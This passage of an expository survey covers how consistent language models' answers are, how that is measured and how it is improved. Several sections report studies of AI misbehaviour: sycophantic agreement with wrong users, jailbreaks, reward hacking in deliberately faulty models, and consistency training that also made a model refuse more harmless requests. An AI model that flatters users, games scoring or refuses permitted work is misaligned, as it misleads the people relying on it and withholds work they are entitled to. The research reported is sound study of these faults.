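
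| Model | Pairs that conflict (c) | Agreeing pairs that are wrong (e) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A consistency test measures c but gives no information about e. Model D, for example, never contradicts itself but is always wrong. Removing contradictions does not necessarily reduce errors. If model A always gave the right answer where it now contradicts itself, its error rate would fall to 4 percent, but if it always gave the wrong one, the rate would rise to 24 percent.

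Agreement is evidence of truth if wrong answers vary more than right ones. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled five answers to each prompt from each model and took the most common as the final answer. The final answer was wrong in 40 of the 421 cases where all five agreed (9.5 percent) and in 61 of the 99 cases where they did not (61.6 percent).

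Overall, 419 final answers were right and 101 were wrong, odds of about 4 to 1. Among unanimous answers, 381 were right and 40 were wrong, odds of about 9.5 to 1. Unanimity improved the odds because the samples agreed for 91 percent of the right answers but only 40 percent of the wrong ones. If those shares had been equal, unanimity would not have been evidence that an answer was right. The wrong answers on which the samples agreed are consistent errors, which more repetition would not have exposed.

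Five samples from one model are also not independent evidence that an answer is true. Treating their agreement as confirmation is like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true.

### Semantic entropy

Arana and colleagues could compare answers easily because each one reduced to a number, a letter or a pass-or-fail result. For free text, the best-known method is semantic entropy, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Three of the four researchers had published the basic idea in 2023. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning another random draw could easily have produced a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model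 sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether each new answer entails the first answer in an existing group and is entailed by it. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
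3. Compute the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is the simple version, which only counts answers. The full version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two perform about equally well. Here is the calculation for ten invented answers to the paracetamol question:

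| Meaning | Sampled answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tablets | "8", "Eight", "Up to 8", "No more than eight", "The maximum is 8", "4 grams, so 8 tablets" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 6 tablets | "6", "Six tablets", "At most six" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 10 tablets | "10" | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they had ten different meanings. Entropy over the exact wording would be 2.30 here because no two answers are worded identically, and it would still be 2.30 if all ten meant 8. But ten answers of "12" would have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as ten answers of "8".

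Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here, low entropy counts as high confidence. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

Across 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over the wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now very old.

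The grouping step can separate answers that do not conflict. Some of one model's sampled answers stated that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service "in 1998", and others gave the date as "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. High semantic entropy therefore shows that the answers differ in meaning, but they may not contradict each other.

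Later researchers tried to reduce the computation the method requires, since generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes simple classifiers that estimate the entropy from a model's internal states, with some loss of accuracy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce computation.

The entailment check may also be unnecessary. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on free-text medical answers, grouping by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.692 and grouping by fixed rules gave 0.686. Arana and colleagues also found that plain entropy over final answers did as well as semantic entropy, but this is weaker evidence because both methods grouped answers by exact match in their tests,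 so the results could hardly have differed.

Their study also shows how much the value of agreement depends on the task. They sampled ten answers per question from open models. Disagreement detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, but only 0.56 on predicting where emergency patients would go next. Agreement between samples on LongHealth was 0.94 when the answer was right and 0.77 when it was wrong. On the emergency cases, it was 0.83 and 0.79, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

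Eryılmaz and colleagues also let the models skip the half of the questions on which their samples disagreed most. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10.2 points on LongHealth and 4.3 points on the emergency cases. They recommend using disagreement to decide which answers need a closer look, "never as a certificate of correctness".

### Adding irrelevant context

A model may repeat a wrong answer partly because it receives an identical prompt each time. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tried to disturb such answers by putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question. One arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, began with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They call their measure Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3:

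C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original question, answers with added context)

D is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers sampled 30 answers in each condition. They tested the added sentences on statistics questions and found that the sentences had no general tendency to raise or lower accuracy.

The tests covered 16 main models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama 3, on six benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC for C3, plain repetition of the question, and the models' stated confidence.

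| Benchmark | C3 | Repetition | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.542 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.496 |

C3 did better than repetition on every benchmark, though often by little. Stated confidence was close to useless.

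Wu and colleagues also report that paraphrasing the question worked worse than repeating it. But on SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrasing is exactly 0.020 below the one for repetition for each of the 16 models, a pattern that separate measurements would almost never produce. Until someone explains it, the comparison with paraphrasing shouldn't count as evidence, and there is reason for some caution about the other results.

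Like subtracting ordinary variation, C3 can make an undecided model look stable. If a model answers "8" half the time and "6" the other half in both conditions, C3 approaches its maximum as the number of samples grows. A tester should therefore also report agreement within each condition.

The weak result on statistics is the most informative one. Suppose that all right answers are stable, and that a share s of wrong answers are just as stable while the rest vary. A right answer then beats the varying wrong ones and ties with the stable ones, so

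AUROC = (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2

In this simplified case, the SVAMP result would mean that about a sixth of errors were stable, and the statistics result would mean that about four-fifths were. The researchers found a cluster of statistics questions to which the models tended to give stable but wrong answers, and they attribute it to shared misconceptions. The answer key could also be wrong for some of those questions, which would produce the same pattern.

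Scores varied widely between models around the average of 0.597. On the statistics questions, C3 scored 0.793 for the largest Llama model and 0.493, slightly worse than chance, for GPT-4.1-nano. Plain repetition did better than C3 for four of the 16 models. Someone who relies on stable answers in a new field therefore needs to check whether a sample of answers is true, because she cannot tell from the stability score whether her questions are more like the arithmetic or the statistics.

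### The "consistency dilemma"

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) argue in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that high consistency can accompany more mistakes. They measured whether a model's judgment of its own output agreed with what it was meant to produce. In one of their 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers it. In another, it gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then judges whether the reasoning is incomplete.

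The tests covered ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept, 0.40 on "none of the above" and −0.08 on incomplete reasoning.

For 49 medical concepts, they compared these scores with how often each model repeated known clinical mistakes. The mistakes came from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, who had models play doctors and patients and turned the errors into short test cases. In one conversation, the model playing the doctor understated the risk of bleeding from taking certain antidepressants with ibuprofen. Medical experts validated 215 of the cases.

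Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models whose own answers were more consistent repeated more of the mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient of 1.116 means that a model with an agreement score of 0.7 would have 25 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake than one with a score of 0.5. If the second model repeated 70 percent of the mistakes, the first would repeat about 74 percent.

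| Analysis | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 tests | 1.116 | 0.036 |
| Without the incomplete-reasoning test | 0.617 | 0.236 |
| All 12 tests, comparing concepts within each model | 0.147 | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The analysis used 440 pairs of a model and a concept, but the effect comes from differences between at most ten models. In one appendix, the researchers report dropping Gemini 3 Pro from the clinical part, but in another they count ten models. Nine seems more likely, since nine models and 49 concepts would make 441 pairs. With so few models, the usual statistical corrections tend to make results look more certain than they are, and here removing a single test makes the result non-significant.

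Models also score higher on this measure when they approve their own work. Ten of the 12 tests end in a yes-or-no judgment, and the model scores a point when it says its output meets the stated condition. A model that always said yes would look more consistent than a strict model that noticed flaws in its own examples, though the strict model might be more careful with patients. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated a tendency to say yes from consistency.

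The choice of mistakes could also distort the comparison, because Proniakin and colleagues kept a case only if Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 repeated the mistake. The test therefore targets the weaknesses of two of the models being compared. Mistral Large's results also fit the dilemma poorly. It handled only 13 percent of the cases correctly, the worst result, yet its answers were less consistent than the average model's on most of the general consistency tests.

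This evidence is too weak to establish that consistent models are more dangerous, but it does support warning hospitals against choosing a model because it tends to approve its own answers. It does not show whether making a particular model more consistent would increase its mistakes. Within each model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept, although each score rested on only a dozen or so noisy results.

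### Whether trust requires consistency at all

The preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson published in 1965, challenges the idea that consistency is a minimum requirement for trust. Suppose a careful author writes a medical handbook with 300 independent claims and is 99 percent sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one mistake. Her 301 statements cannot all be true, but each is reasonable, and the preface makes her more trustworthy. A chatbot that writes a long report and warns that the report contains errors is in the same position.

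The best reply is that the paradox justifies accepting a contradiction only when it is spread over many statements. If k statements cannot all be true, at most k − 1 of them can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most k − 1. For the author's 301 statements, that limit is 300, so she can be nearly certain of every claim. For two conflicting answers, the limit is 1, so they cannot both be more likely than not. A patient who is told that the maximum dose is 8 tablets and then that it is 6 cannot reasonably rely on both answers.

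This suggests asking for coherent probabilities rather than consistent flat statements. The author can coherently give each claim a probability of 99 percent and "there is a mistake somewhere" a probability of 95 percent. The small model that Imel and Qin tested was not coherent, because its probabilities for a claim and its complement added up to 1.18 on average instead of 1.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended coherence with an argument about betting. Suppose someone gives a token a 0.75 probability of being red and a 0.43 probability of being blue, when it must be one or the other. She should be willing to pay 75p for a ticket worth £1 if the token is red, and 43p for one worth £1 if it is blue. Buying both would cost her £1.18, and she would get back £1 whichever colour it is.

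She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, so a later argument, associated with the philosopher James Joyce, appeals to accuracy instead. Measure the error by squaring the distance of each probability from the truth (1 for the true claim and 0 for the false one) and adding the results. Subtracting 0.09 from each probability gives the coherent pair 0.66 and 0.34:

| The token is | Error for 0.75 and 0.43 | Error for 0.66 and 0.34 |
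|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.247 | 0.231 |
| Blue | 0.887 | 0.871 |

The coherent pair is more accurate whichever colour the token is. So anyone with incoherent probabilities could have been more accurate, and could have known this in advance.

But the argument does not show that every coherent source is better than every incoherent one. If the token is red, the coherent pair 0.05 and 0.95 has an error of 1.805, more than seven times that of the incoherent pair. The guaranteed reduction in error from becoming coherent is small. For two complementary claims, it equals half the square of the discrepancy. A discrepancy of 0.18 gives a reduction of 0.016, and a discrepancy of 0.02 gives 0.0002.

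Full coherence is also impossible for any limited reasoner, because it requires certainty about every logical and mathematical truth. Someone who thinks a distant digit of π has a 10 percent chance of being 7 is incoherent in this strict sense, since mathematics fixes the digit, but no one would trust her less for it.

People also trust human experts who are inconsistent. In 2016, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues described a study in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. In another study, software developers estimated on two different days how long the same task would take, and their estimates differed by 71 percent on average.

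Experts make logical mistakes too. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that doctors often judged a patient more likely to have two symptoms, such as breathlessness and partial paralysis, than to have partial paralysis. That cannot be true, because every patient with both symptoms has partial paralysis. On average, 91 percent of the doctors made this kind of mistake.

If patients can reasonably trust doctors who are sometimes inconsistent, perfect consistency cannot be necessary for trust. The strongest reply is that patients trust doctors for other reasons, including their training, their legal responsibility and the option of a second opinion. The medical profession also treats inconsistency as a fault and tries to reduce it, for example through written guidelines. A second opinion is more useful when its errors are independent of those in the first. Mancoridis and Hitzig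 cite studies in which leading models often made the same mistakes, so asking a second model may help less than asking a second doctor.

This reply explains why a patient might accept more inconsistency from a doctor than from a model, but it does not make perfect consistency necessary for either. Perfect consistency matters less than how often a source gives conflicting answers to the questions people will actually ask, and whether anyone will notice. A fair comparison would put the same reworded questions to doctors and models, which the studies of contradiction rates described so far did not do.

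## Why answers disagree and how models are made more consistent

When a model gives a patient two different limits on how many tablets to take, the cause may be random sampling, a rounding difference on the server, an ambiguous question, sensitivity to wording or a mishandled negation. Each cause needs a different fix, so a tester should identify it first.

### Finding the cause

Suppose a model tells Ann, an adult, that her limit is 8 tablets, and then says 6 when she rewords the question. A tester can look for the cause in four steps:

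1. Ask the first wording again several times on the same day, each time in a new conversation. If the answers vary, the rewording may have had nothing to do with the disagreement.
2. Set the temperature to zero, or fix the seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws), and repeat. If the answers now agree, random sampling caused the variation. If they still vary, the likely cause is the server's arithmetic.
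3. Remove any ambiguity. "A day" becomes "any period of 24 hours", and the question states Ann's weight. If both wordings now produce the same answer, the fault was in the question.
4. Change one feature at a time, such as a synonym, then the passive voice, then a negation, then the contrapositive. A change that produces an incompatible answer shows what the model handles badly.

The second step can hide how close the model is to giving another answer, so the tester should keep her tally from the first step.

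Two causes can also act together. For example, sampling can vary the answers to each wording of a question, while rewording the question changes which answer is most probable.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A fixed seed controls the random draws but not the rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Computing (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, while computing 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

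Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. Other users' requests can therefore alter the last digits of a token's probability. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new token.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Those two answers are compatible, because Queens is part of New York City.

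The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. However, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds on the lab's improved version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown, with the server's total output falling by 56 percent when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed exact repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full independence from the batch is stricter than necessary and tries to use scheduling to get repeatable output with less slowdown.

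Stored calculations are another source of variation. Servers often save their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with one request at a time, which rules out batching. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token. Turning on reuse changed the path Qwen2.5-7B took in 37.4 percent of 80 multi-step tasks, and in 82.5 percent when its parameters were compressed to 4 bits. Each task took about ten requests, so there were many chances for a token to change. On single arithmetic problems, reuse made some answers right and others wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

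Rounding matters most when the model is uncertain about the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had a significant effect on a token's probability when that probability was between about 0.2 and 0.8, and a negligible effect when it was near 0 or 1. If a model states different tablet limits across runs at temperature zero, exact arithmetic would make its answer repeatable, but the model would still be close to giving the other answer.

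### Where wording takes effect inside a model

In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked inside models to find out why layout affects their answers. They presented each question in eight layouts that differed only in spacing and in whether labels such as "Question" were in capitals. Depending on the layout, GPT-4o answered "What can machines do that humans cannot?" with "fly", "answering questions" or "perform work".

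A question counted as inconsistent if the eight layouts did not all produce the same answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o was inconsistent on 7 percent of questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10 percent. Three people took a similar test on true-or-false questions. Two had inconsistency rates of 0 and 1.3 percent. The third had a rate of 16 percent, probably because of lapses in attention, since that person's rate was 24 percent when the layout never changed.

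For each pair of layouts, the researchers measured how many formatting features differed, how far apart the Llama model's internal vectors were, and whether the answers matched. In the most predictive layer, pairs with more formatting differences tended to have vectors farther apart (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.92, depending on the task), and pairs with vectors farther apart tended to have fewer matching answers (−0.31 to −0.64). The link between distance and disagreement was strongest in the middle of the network, typically in layers 10 to 18 of 32.

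Kang and colleagues conclude that the model fails to separate form from meaning, but their evidence is only correlational. The problem is that the model's record of whether a label is in capitals affects its answer. Keeping such a record is not necessarily a mistake.

An experiment on sycophancy, a different kind of inconsistency in which a model tends to agree with a user who is wrong, gives more direct evidence that internal states matter. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Gemma 2 2B questions with a misleading hint, but replaced its internal vectors for the prompt with those it had computed without the hint. The model then resisted the hint 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Replacing the vectors in a single layer raised the figure only to 65 percent, so a fix aimed at one layer may not be enough.

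Kang and colleagues tried three fixes: supplying one relevant fact, taking the most common of ten sampled answers, and fine-tuning the model on correct answers in all eight layouts. None of these edited the middle layers directly. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Repair | Test | Inconsistent before (%) | Inconsistent after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a fact | Science questions | 9 | 7 |
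| Voting | Arithmetic, with written reasoning | 75 | 52 |
| Voting | CommonsenseQA | 10 | 14 |
| Fine-tuning | CommonsenseQA | 10 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | CommonsenseQA, with worked examples in the prompt | 51 | 13 |
| Fine-tuning | CommonsenseQA, in 32 new layouts | 18 | 21 |

Voting made one result worse, probably because it relies on random samples, whereas the original test always used the most probable token. In the last row, the model had already trained on the same questions in other layouts. Its accuracy rose from 76 to 92 percent, but layout still affected its answers. If the researchers used all 244 training questions, a rise of 3 points amounts to only about seven questions. So the result shows that fine-tuning did not help with new layouts, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning did harm.

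In 2023, Raj and colleagues tried a variation on voting in which the model sees several of its own answers and chooses one. They report gains of up to 47 percent in accuracy and up to sevenfold in consistency, though the models they used are now very old.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so nothing in it directly penalizes two answers for conflicting. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a term that scores related answers together:

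maximize L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)]

Here θ is the model's parameters and L(θ) is an ordinary training objective, such as the probability that the model gives the correct answers in its training data. The model gives answers y₁ and y₂ to two related questions, x₁ and x₂. The function φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. E is the average over the model's possible answers, and λ is the weight given to consistency.

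The function φ should reward a model for giving the same answer when a question is reworded and the opposite answer when a yes-or-no question is negated. A model trained only on rewordings isn't trained to reverse its answer, and it might even learn to ignore a "not" as it ignores other changes in wording.

The term L(θ) is essential because the easiest way to be consistent is to give every question the same answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained on consistency alone. It answered "Yes" to every question about medical images, and its accuracy fell to chance. Training it on correct answers as well prevented this.

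Correct answers are not always available. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, used the model's own majority vote instead. They put each question in 4 to 15 wordings, and if more than half produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer to all of them:

loss = −(1/V) Σᵥ log p(majority answer | wording v)

Training reduced a loss in which V is the number of wordings. Questions with no majority answer were skipped. A second term in the loss pulled the model's probabilities for the other wordings towards those for the wordings on which it gave the majority answer most confidently.

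On 11 datasets, this raised the average pairwise agreement of Qwen2.5-3B by 11.6 percentage points. Its average F1 score, a measure of correctness out of 100, rose by 8.9 points. Most of the gain came from the majority vote, which alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4.

The benefit also extended to wordings the model had not trained on, unlike the benefit of Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning. Their eight layouts differed in only three small features, which may have given the model too little variety to learn from. *RoParQ* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models about as stable as larger ones.

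Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing a misleading addition as if the addition weren't there. Some additions stated a preference for a wrong answer, and others were jailbreaks, text designed to trick a model into fulfilling a harmful request. The training reduced sycophancy without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test, and it cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. However, it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests that looked harmful.

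### When training makes errors uniform

Training on a majority vote helps when the majority is right and does harm when it is wrong. Consider an invented model that answers 100 yes-or-no questions in five wordings each. It gets four of the five wordings right for 60 questions, but only two of the five right for the other 40. If the training works perfectly, the majority answer replaces all the others:

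| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 52 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 64 | 60 |
| Questions right in every wording | 0 | 60 |
| Questions wrong in every wording | 0 | 40 |

Before training, a tester who compared the answers to all five wordings would have seen a contradiction in each of the 40 bad questions. After training, the answers to those questions are consistently wrong, so she would miss the errors. Agreement produced by training is therefore weaker evidence of truth than agreement that arises without it.

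Hejabi and colleagues saw a mild form of this on their hardest tasks.

| Task for Qwen2.5-3B | Agreement before and after (%) | F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the end of a story (StoryCloze) | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| Choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC) | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

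The changes in the last two rows are small and could be noise. Still, agreement rose while correctness did not on the tasks where the model's majority answers were initially least reliable.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested the danger directly. The researchers fine-tuned open models to produce 108 models with specific faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was reward hacking, which means exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. Another was sycophancy, which they tested with questions such as whether 8 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6).

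Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, by an average of 55 percentage points with the most effective method. But it usually made sycophancy worse, reducing it in only 25 percent of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking breaks down easily because it takes many different forms, whereas agreeing with the user is a stable habit that the training reinforces.

This seems to conflict with the reduction in sycophancy that Irpan and colleagues found, but the models behaved differently before training. Gemini already answered most questions well when they contained no hint, so its own answers were good training targets. The faulty models were already sycophantic, and their targets often contained the fault.

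The danger is probably smaller for ordinary chatbots. In one comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by 20 points in versions without instruction training but hardly changed in versions with it. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct stable faults before consistency training and to test for them again afterwards.

### Repair by solver

A program can also correct a model's answers without changing the model. In *BeliefBank* (2021), each answer becomes a statement whose weight is the model's confidence in it. The system adds logical links between statements, which have weights too. A solver, a program that works out whether formal statements can all be true together, then looks for the least costly set of changes:

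cost = λ × (total weight of the answers it changes) + (total weight of the links it breaks)

The researchers tuned λ on separate data to balance the two parts. Computer scientists call this kind of optimization problem weighted MaxSAT, short for "maximum satisfiability". *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an earlier paper on the same system, shows how to write a link for the solver. "If a poodle is a dog, it has a tail" becomes "a poodle has a tail, or a poodle is not a dog". Only saying that a poodle is a dog without a tail breaks this link.

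Suppose that Ann weighs 38 kg, which makes her limit four tablets, and a model gives these answers:

- A, with confidence 0.9: the limit is eight tablets for every adult, whatever they weigh. (False)
- B, with confidence 0.8: Ann weighs 38 kg. (True)
- C, with confidence 0.6: Ann's limit is four tablets. (True)

Link 1 says that A and C cannot both be true. Link 2 says that if Ann weighs 40 kg or less, her limit is four tablets. For now, let λ be 1 and let the solver break neither link. These are the five cheapest combinations:

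| A | B | C | Cost | Link 1 | Link 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0 | broken | kept |
| true | true | false | 0.6 | kept | broken |
| true | false | true | 0.8 | broken | kept |
| false | true | true | 0.9 | kept | kept |
| true | false | false | 1.4 | kept | kept |

If the solver has only link 1, it rejects C, because that repair has the lowest penalty, 0.6. This makes the answers consistent, but it discards the true limit and keeps the false one, so Ann could take twice her safe dose. If the solver has both links, rejecting C means rejecting B as well, for a total penalty of 1.4. Rejecting A has a penalty of only 0.9, so the solver correctly rejects A.

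The weight of the link matters too. If link 2 has a weight of 0.2 and the solver can break it, the penalty for rejecting C is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. That is less than 0.9, so the solver discards the true limit again.

The result also depends on how the combinations are scored. If the three confidences were independent probabilities, the most probable combination that keeps both links would be the last row of the table, at 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072. The correct row would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. Here, adding the confidences gives the right answer and multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong one, but other numbers could reverse this. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (2023) notes that an inconsistent set of data can often be repaired in several ways, and that database researchers may prefer the repair with the fewest changes. This convention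 is reasonable, but it does not always select the true answer.

*BeliefBank* used links that its researchers had fixed in advance. According to Raj and colleagues, ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, took a similar approach but used a second language model to help estimate the links for each case. The method can therefore be used on new subjects, but a wrong link can lead the solver to reject a true answer. In *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), the links come from the model's own beliefs about which statements support an answer, and the system drops any link that still conflicts with the corrected statements.

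A newer method leaves the correction to the model. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), the solver finds a small set of rules that cannot all hold, and the system shows these rules to the model that wrote them. The model can correct a rule that misstates the problem, or leave the rules alone if the problem has no solution. The system allows up to three rounds of repair.

Pres and colleagues also discuss two cases in which researchers used logical links to fine-tune models, which makes the correction part of the model. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues measured whether models agree with their own answers, then fine-tuned a model on the answers that passed this test. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) developed "deductive closure training", which Pres and colleagues compare to finding the nearest set of probabilities that satisfies the logical constraints and training the model towards it. Such training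 can spread a new fact to the statements that follow from it, but it can also spread a mistake. A model trained on the answers that keep A and reject C would learn to give Ann the wrong limit.

### What each repair leaves unsolved

| Repair | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero or a fixed seed | Random sampling | Rounding, wording, negation |
| Arithmetic that does not depend on the batch or on stored calculations | Rounding | Random sampling, wording, negation |
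| A more precise question | Ambiguity | Every cause that lies in the model or the server |
| Voting over several samples | Much of the variation from sampling | Wordings that shift the most common answer |
| Consistency training | Kinds of rewording similar to those in training | Negation, unless the training includes it |
| MaxSAT repair | Conflicts that the links cover, including those from negation | Missing or wrong links, and the model itself |
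| Logically constrained fine-tuning | Conflicts similar to those in training | Links that the training did not cover |

A tester should therefore check again whether a model handles "not" correctly after consistency training, even if its answers to reworded questions now agree. These repairs cannot correct a consistent error that conflicts with nothing else the model says, so someone has to compare the answer with an outside source.

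## Checking an answer with formal logic

A program can compare a model's answer with an outside source if both are in a formal language. Hybrid systems differ in how much of the reasoning they leave to the language model. In the most symbolic designs, people write the rules and a program does the reasoning. In the least symbolic, a language model answers freely and a solver checks only whether the finished answer follows from a written policy.

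### Rules written by hand

Lenat's team wrote nearly all of Cyc's tens of millions of rules by hand, which took about 2,000 person-years. They looked for knowledge that writers assume readers already have. For example, readers of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" know that the wet head is the horse's, so the team recorded that animals have heads and barns do not.

An inference engine, a program that derives conclusions from stored statements, uses these rules to answer questions. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To find out whether the person is smiling, the engine assumes that they are not and applies rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". After several steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption. The steps also serve as an explanation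 of the answer.

The rules hold only by default, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof. When arguments conflict, Cyc usually follows the more specific one. For example, if most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc would conclude that Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, speaks Basque.

People often make statements about other people's beliefs, hopes and fears, and only a very expressive logic can represent them all. But the more a logic can express, the longer a program may take to work out what follows. Most symbolic systems therefore use a simpler language, sometimes one without "every" or "some". Cyc instead stores its knowledge in an expressive language and reasons with more than 1,100 specialized programs, each fast at one kind of problem. One handles chains of locations by storing every result in advance, so it can look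 up whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

Cyc also had a general theorem prover that could in principle attempt any question. Lenat reports that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that his team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Cyc can therefore represent much more than it can reason about, and its failure to find a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false.

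Lenat and Marcus propose five ways to join Cyc to a language model:

- Cyc could challenge the model's claims and reject false ones.
- Cyc could generate millions of true common-sense statements for training the model.
- The model could translate text into Cyc's language, and Cyc could correct the translation and store it.
- Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation, and either system could put them into English.
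- Cyc could supply the reasoning and sources behind an answer.

These were mostly plans. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate into logic a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the formula looked nearly right but had the date, not the person, touching the object. The last proposal had a precedent in a project with the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc searched for chains of causes that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases.

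### A model that translates and a solver that reasons

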